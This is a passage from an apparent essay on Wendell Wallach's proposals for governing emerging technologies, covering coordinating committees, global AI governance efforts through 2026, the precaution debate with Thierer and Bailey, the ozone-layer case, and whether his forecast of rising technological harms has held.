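The paper also proposes that governments punish people who cause harm by violating soft standards. That would make the standards much like laws, even though no legislature wrote them.

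### Gatekeepers, capture and rival committees

In Reason, Ronald Bailey says that the committees would "function as gatekeepers", giving or refusing everyone else permission to develop technology. This misdescribes the design, because a GCC could not license or ban anything, and Marchant and Wallach say that it must not usurp the authority of regulators. But Bailey's worry becomes more reasonable if indirect enforcement works well. A small company that could not get insurance, grants or government contracts without following a committee's code would, in practice, need the committee's approval.

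Bailey also argues that committees would have missed the most serious harms. Nobody foresaw that the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, so no committee would have blocked them. He is right about prediction, but warnings also matter after a harm is discovered. Scientists identified the danger in 1974, and governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals, until 1987. A body whose job was to press for action might have shortened those 13 years.

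Adam Thierer, writing for Technology Liberation Front, was more sympathetic and asked harder questions. He asked how anyone would tell which committee was the definitive one for its field. He feared that established companies might capture a committee, or that a technology's loudest opponents might use one as a "heckler's veto". He also asked what the penalty would be for ignoring a committee's guidelines, given that developers can move to a more permissive country.

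The 2018 paper partly answers Thierer's objection about penalties. Mixed funding would reduce the danger of capture but not remove it. Marchant and Wallach have no answer to his objection about rival committees, although they say that having several coordinating bodies for one technology would defeat the purpose. Thierer did not oppose the idea of coordinating committees, and pointed out that the FTC and the Commerce Department already brought companies and critics together to write codes of conduct. By 2023, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he was calling continuous coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies "essential". His dispute with Wallach is mostly about how much to plan in advance.

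Marchant and Wallach acknowledged that they had not settled who would choose a committee's members or to whom it would answer, and they called funding probably the most problematic question. They also saw that a committee's credibility and influence would each depend on the other. They wrote that some readers might find the plan "hopelessly naive".

### The attempts

Wallach made the first attempt to create a committee in 2016, with a project called Building Global Infrastructure to Ensure that AI and Robotics are Beneficial. He and Marchant had recommended a pilot with a single American committee. They now wanted a global committee with regional partners, partly because no country can decide alone whether to restrict autonomous weapons. The project produced presentations and papers, including a chapter in The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, but did not create a committee.

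The 2018 paper proposed to start with a global congress on neutral ground. The congress would write preliminary guidelines for algorithms that nobody can fully explain. The guidelines would set out which of these algorithms were exempt from transparency rules, what tests the risky ones had to pass, and where people should never use them.

Wallach organized the congress with the World Technology Network and the Carnegie Council. According to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), it was due to open at the National Museum in Prague on April 16, 2020. Six weeks before the opening, the pandemic forced the organizers to postpone it. In Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance*, a webinar that May, Wallach said that China had committed to attend and that the Trump administration had been considering it. He also warned that the congress might have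 little clout. The organizers held two online sessions in the spring of 2021.

Besides the pandemic, Wallach faced an increasingly crowded field. When he began planning, hardly any international body was working on AI governance in general. By the first online session, Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), he could cite counts of more than 150 lists of AI principles, and the United Nations and several groups of rich countries had started initiatives. He and Marchant had advised trying the first committee in an uncrowded field, but by then they had missed what the book calls the inflection point.

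The congress did not produce the guidelines on opaque algorithms. Its website, ICGAI, lists as its main result a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, which grew out of a Stanford workshop with 20 to 25 experts, some from Microsoft and Google. The network would help governments, companies and the people affected by AI cooperate. Wallach also described proposals for such groups to elect their own representatives, because he disliked the "patronizing inclusivity" in which the powerful choose who speaks for everyone else. Elections give a body more legitimacy than eminent elders do, though somebody still has to decide which groups can vote. In December 2021, after the congress had held its last session, Johnson and Bowman named it among the more promising institutions for governing AI.

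Wallach also tried working through governments. In 2020, Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach asked the G20 group of large economies to create a permanent committee of national leaders and other representatives in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. If that was too much to ask, they suggested starting with a voluntary forum. They predicted that great-power rivalry and the G20's resistance to reform would get in the way, and the G20 did not create the committee.

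The last version came in 2023, when the Carnegie Council and IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, published a framework after workshops in Paris and Geneva. Its five parts, listed in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), are a neutral technical body to identify the most widely accepted standards, a global AI observatory, a body with limited enforcement powers, independent certification, and free technical tools for checking AI systems. The observatory would keep public registers of accidents, new applications, each system's testing history, and the sources of data and models. The council admitted that its outline "begs countless questions", including how to keep such bodies neutral.

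The observatory is the GCC under another name. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen list the GCC and the governance network among earlier proposals for something similar. In 2015, Wallach and Marchant had treated legislation as a last resort, but Wallach and his new co-authors wanted an international regime with enforcement powers, and regretted that "we are forced to rely on soft law" until governments agreed to one.

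### Who does this work in 2026

The United Nations has come closest to building what Wallach wanted. In 2021 he said its plan for an advisory body on AI looked very similar to the governance network. The UN set up that body in 2023. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists "coordination gaps" among the main failings in AI governance and recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office within the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue. Wallach says his group's ideas fed into the UN's work, but many others were proposing similar bodies, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves.

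The panel assesses evidence, and its findings cover seven areas, from technical trends to human rights, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. The dialogue is less settled. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) described calls to coordinate it with several other UN processes that cover the same ground, but said nobody yet knew how to do so. Thierer's question about the definitive committee applies here too.

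Another possibility is that AI does not need a central coordinator. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a distributed network can respond to AI's rapid pace, and that governments should not try to consolidate it. A clearinghouse would still be useful in such a network, but nobody would need to direct the whole network.

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for soft governance to fail. The European Commission then had experts draft a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. This reverses Wallach and Marchant's order, because the law came first and the soft code fills in the details. The Act also supplies the credible threat that a GCC would have lacked. It applies even to Meta, which refused to sign the code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has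 been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In June 2026 a US presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their top models. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. This is far closer to Bailey's gatekeeper than anything Wallach proposed, even though the administration had said it did not intend to require licenses.

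Both cases count against "soft governance first" as a rule for the most powerful AI systems. Soft measures remain useful for working out what a law should require, and for risks that no law covers yet. The American case also suggests that delaying legislation does not stop government from intervening. When officials become alarmed, they use whatever powers they already have, including some that legislators designed for other purposes.

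Some soft governance has developed without a committee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees, and OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors the next month. These reviewers can warn of dangers that other outsiders would miss, but both companies can redact what the reviewers publish.

| Committee function | Who does it for AI in late 2026 | What is missing |
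|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI policies; the UN panel reviews evidence | One collection covering all countries |
| Finding gaps and overlaps | Nobody full-time; the UN dialogue can discuss them | A staff with this as its job |
| Early warning | The UN panel, the EU AI Office, US government testing, outside evaluators | A duty to share what they find |
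| Forum for all parties | The UN dialogue | Power to settle anything |
| Negotiating codes | The European Commission, for its code under the AI Act | A counterpart outside the EU |
| Trusted public source | The UN panel comes closest | A long record, and speed |

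## How did reviewers judge the book, and has its main prediction held up?

Most reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly called it a "thoughtful polemic" and found its case convincing, but the reviewer was less enthusiastic about the remedies and ended with an "uneasy feeling that the barn door seems stuck open". The reviewer for Ars Technica compared it to a long list of dystopian novels and films, but added that Wallach's dystopias are real, or soon could be. Hachette, which now owns Basic Books, also quotes praise from Nature ("this magisterial study"), New Scientist and Kirkus Reviews. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, and they aren't always careful with them. Simon & Schuster's page for the reissue credits to Nature a sentence that Hachette credits to New Scientist.

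Eleonore Pauwels, in Issues in Science and Technology, was sympathetic but found "a whiff of science fiction" in the prose, "maybe more fiction than science". Her examples include designer babies and "mindclones", digital copies of a person's mind. The Ars Technica reviewer also thought it almost silly to debate uploaded minds, but came round to Wallach's reason for doing so. He wants people to decide how much risk they will accept while a technology still seems unreal, because afterwards it is too late. People who debate a technology that early know very little about it, which is the Collingridge dilemma again, and they may spend time on one that never arrives. Gene-edited babies were born three years after the book came out, but uploaded minds are still fiction.

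Pauwels thinks the book's most important message is that democracies should shape technology according to their values. Wallach recommends citizen panels, in which a representative cross section of the population studies a subject and advises lawmakers. The members hear information and opinions beyond what politicians, experts and interest groups usually offer. A panel also works when the wider public isn't paying attention, which is often the case. In June 2015, a petition to the White House for a federal robotics commission got 14 of the 100,000 signatures it needed (Etopia News, *Conflict arises between "permissionless innovation" and "Governance Coordinating Committees"*, 2015). Getting governments to follow a panel's advice is harder. In 2020, a French panel of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his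 government weakened or dropped many.

### Precaution or permission

The main dispute over the book is about who has to prove what before a new technology goes ahead. Under the precautionary principle, developers must first show that they can manage the dangers. Under permissionless innovation, they may proceed unless somebody makes a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm, and society deals with any other problems as they appear. In the launch talk, Wallach associated precaution with the European Union and the opposite approach with the United States, but he admitted that Europe applies precaution very unevenly and that Americans apply it in many areas. In medicine, for example, no company may sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and works.

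Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, reviewed the book for Technology Liberation Front. He called it "by far the most thoughtful and interesting" of the many books critical of technology he had read. He estimated that Wallach asks several hundred questions, and he thought they were good but wanted more answers. Wallach asks when precaution makes sense and when it is an overreaction, but never gives a test for telling them apart. Thierer thought the book's weakest claim was that the accelerating pace of technology "undermines the quality of each of our lives", because Wallach offers so little evidence for it. Both criticisms are fair. The pacing problem is that oversight lags behind technology, and that alone doesn't show that people are worse off.

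Thierer admits that everyone in the field, including himself, has been vague about when precaution is justified, and he offers a rough test. Precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments rightly restrict. He also finds caution easier to justify for human cloning and genetic experiments, which could change what it means to be human.

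If a harm has to meet all five criteria, the test leaves out some of the worst dangers. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, but the pandemic is highly improbable in any given year, so the test wouldn't rule out the experiment. It is also strange to require that an irreversible harm be immediate, because people can only prevent such a harm before it happens, however far away it is.

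Precaution also comes in milder forms than the one Thierer opposes. Thierer cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that steps to avert one catastrophe can create another, but a reply to Ronald Bailey on DeSmog quotes Sunstein's remark that weak versions of the precautionary principle, the kind that lead people to buy smoke detectors, are "unobjectionable and important". In *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, Todt and Luján (2014) use examples of real regulation to argue that precaution does not necessarily curtail innovation. Stirling (2016) complains that critics often pay little attention to the form precaution takes in practice. Wallach's version is fairly mild too, since he prefers voluntary measures and concedes that regulation can slow beneficial research.

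### Bailey's case for trial and error

Bailey is less sympathetic to precaution. In Reason, he says that technological progress is going "way too slowly" and that it works by trial and error, with people deploying technologies and then fixing problems as they arise. He disputes five of the cases Wallach uses to argue that technology needs control.

Bailey is strongest on genetically modified crops. Wallach writes that their long-term effect on humans is unknown, though he admits there is no substantial evidence that they are riskier than other food. Bailey replies that every independent scientific organization that has evaluated the crops has found them safe to eat, and a large 2016 review by the US National Academies supported him. Bailey also corrects Wallach on eucalyptus trees, which settlers brought to California in the 1850s and which Wallach treats as a warning about releasing engineered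 organisms. Wallach says the eucalyptus forests do not support many native animals, but a 2002 study by the biologist Dov Sax found almost as many species in them as in native forests. The species were different, however, so the trees did change what lives there.

Bailey is less convincing on energy. Wallach cites a German study in which children under five who lived within 5 kilometers of a nuclear plant had twice the usual rate of leukemia. Bailey answers with a French study that found no such pattern. But another French study, published in 2012, found nearly double the rate within 5 kilometers. It found no link with the estimated radiation dose, so the cause is still unknown. On fracking, Bailey says that defective well casings have contaminated groundwater, but that fracking itself has not. But companies cannot frack without wells, so the harms of fracking have to include contamination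 from defective ones.

### What happened with the ozone layer

Bailey's remaining case is the damage to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. He writes that nobody could have foreseen the damage, and that Wallach agrees. He blames hydrofluorocarbons, but the chemicals responsible were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Hydrofluorocarbons, a later replacement, contain no chlorine and so don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

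Companies began selling CFCs around 1930. They replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and they seemed safe because they hardly react with anything. After a 1972 workshop, 19 manufacturers formed a panel to look for possible harms, and the panel went on to spend at least $20 million on research.

Two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, found the problem in 1974. CFCs are stable enough to survive until they drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published a warning, and there was a call for a boycott. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) charts the impact of the boycott and the later treaty. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978.

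Scientists had the mechanism right but badly underestimated the damage. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* reports that a 1982 National Academy of Sciences evaluation suggested the world would lose 5 to 9 percent of its ozone over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had already fallen by about 30 percent. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size, or in that place and season.

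Governments acted quickly after that because they had already prepared. Two months before the British paper appeared, 28 countries had agreed in the Vienna Convention to share information on CFCs and to regulate them if the science justified it. As Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains, the convention also gave the UN's environment program the power to start negotiating limits. Those negotiations produced the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed on September 16, 1987.

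A committee that blocked CFCs in 1930 would have kept poisonous refrigerants in people's kitchens, which supports Bailey. But Molina and Rowland foresaw the harm 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the American ban on CFC spray cans took effect as a precaution, while the danger was still a theory. Binding worldwide limits came only after the damage was visible, which fits Bailey's account better, but the error did lasting harm. Scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until about 2066.

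Wallach could have made more of the CFC case, which is a better example of people using an inflection point than either bird flu or gene patents. CFCs had already been on sale for more than 40 years, so this was not upstream governance, and the easy substitutes for spray cans helped. The case is also a problem for Thierer's test. In 1974 the harm looked decades away and scientists disagreed about how likely it was, so under his criteria governments should probably have waited.

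Somebody also has to judge whether a warning like Molina and Rowland's is sound. Wallach and another of his opponents, Robert Atkinson, both wanted an organization to do this. Atkinson was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Technology: Problem Solver or Dangerous Master?* (2015) announced a debate between the two men for July 15, 2015, and both gave their views beforehand in BRINK News' *Should We Fear the 'Rise of the Robots'?* Atkinson said that the new technologies were "not dangerous, they're not our master", and that Americans had become "Europeanized" in dwelling on risk. Self-driving cars might kill a few people a year, he said, but human drivers kill hundreds. About 35,000 people actually died on American roads that year, which makes his argument stronger. But he also wanted the government to revive the Office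 of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. Wallach wanted one of his coordinating committees to do similar work.

At another event that summer, which ITIF (2015) summarized, Atkinson supported work on AI safety but worried that "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or cause a backlash that stopped progress. Since then, the warnings have become much more prominent, and investment in AI has grown enormously.

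### The prediction at the halfway point

Wallach forecast a dramatic rise over 20 years in harms "made possible by" new technologies, and a little more than half of that time has passed. Bailey says history suggests the opposite, because people live longer and healthier lives than their ancestors did. But that is evidence about average lives, not about the disasters Wallach forecast.

Testing the forecast requires settling several questions that Wallach left open. His list of harms covers almost anything that can go wrong, so it makes sense to start with harms that have been counted in the same way since at least 2015. The choice between totals and rates also matters. Total accidents can rise simply because more people use a technology. Victims have reason to care about the total, but the rate per flight or per user is a better guide to whether technology is slipping out of control.

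The phrase "made possible by" is the hardest part of the forecast to judge. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, that one accident fulfilled the forecast within five years. If it came from wild animals, technology contributed mainly through the air travel that spread it. Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so it is better to leave the pandemic out and look at smaller harms with clearer causes.

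Aviation is a good test of Wallach's reasoning because air travel is about as complex and tightly coupled as anything people do, yet it has become safer. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted one accident for every 456,000 flights from 2011 to 2015 and one for every 810,000 from 2020 to 2024, a 44 percent fall in the rate. The exception was two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software acted on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing.

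Online crime, by contrast, has grown, and it is a reasonable example of a technology making harm possible. Victims reported losses of $1.07 billion to the FBI's internet crime center in 2015 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Inflation explains little of this. Complaints roughly tripled, which may be because more people now know where to report, but the average loss per complaint also rose about fivefold. Fraud is much older than computers, but the internet lets a criminal reach millions of strangers from another country, and cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect the money.

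Recorded AI incidents are also rising. Stanford's AI Index reported 233 for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before, based on a public database that relies mostly on news reports. This is weaker evidence because the count depends on what journalists find interesting, includes both deaths and embarrassing fake images, and has no useful baseline from before 2015. AI use also grew very quickly, so incidents per user may have fallen.

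The forecast looks right for online crime, wrong for aviation, and unproven for technology in general. Complexity alone cannot explain the difference. It does cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. But aviation has independent crash investigators, systems that let pilots report near misses without punishment, and regulators who can ground a whole fleet. Nobody has comparable power over online fraud. This contrast supports Wallach's argument about weak oversight more than his argument about complexity.

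### What Wallach changed his mind about

In the preface to the reissue, Wallach says he was wrong about clean energy, whose cost fell toward that of fossil fuels much faster than he had predicted. He attributes this to growing acceptance, government investment and economies of scale. Electricity from new solar farms became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. In his 2015 review, Bailey had asked where the cheap solar power was. Large subsidies, notably in Germany and China, helped bring it about, which fits poorly with Bailey's conclusion that the governance of innovation is "the truly dangerous master".

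Wallach also regrets that the book did not fully cover the rise of digital wealth and the power of the people who own it. He writes that hundreds of thousands of businesses suffered during the pandemic while technology companies' shares soared. He now expects leading AI companies to welcome regulations that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Thierer feared something similar would happen to the coordinating committees. Wallach's answer is a large, informed public that can push back.

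Wallach does not list the mRNA vaccines among his mistakes, but their success is awkward for his argument that society should slow down. He accepts that countless people would have died waiting for traditional vaccines. Still, the mRNA vaccines do not justify dropping precaution, because Pfizer and Moderna ran trials with more than 70,000 volunteers before American regulators authorized their vaccines for the public. The companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments took on much of the financial risk.
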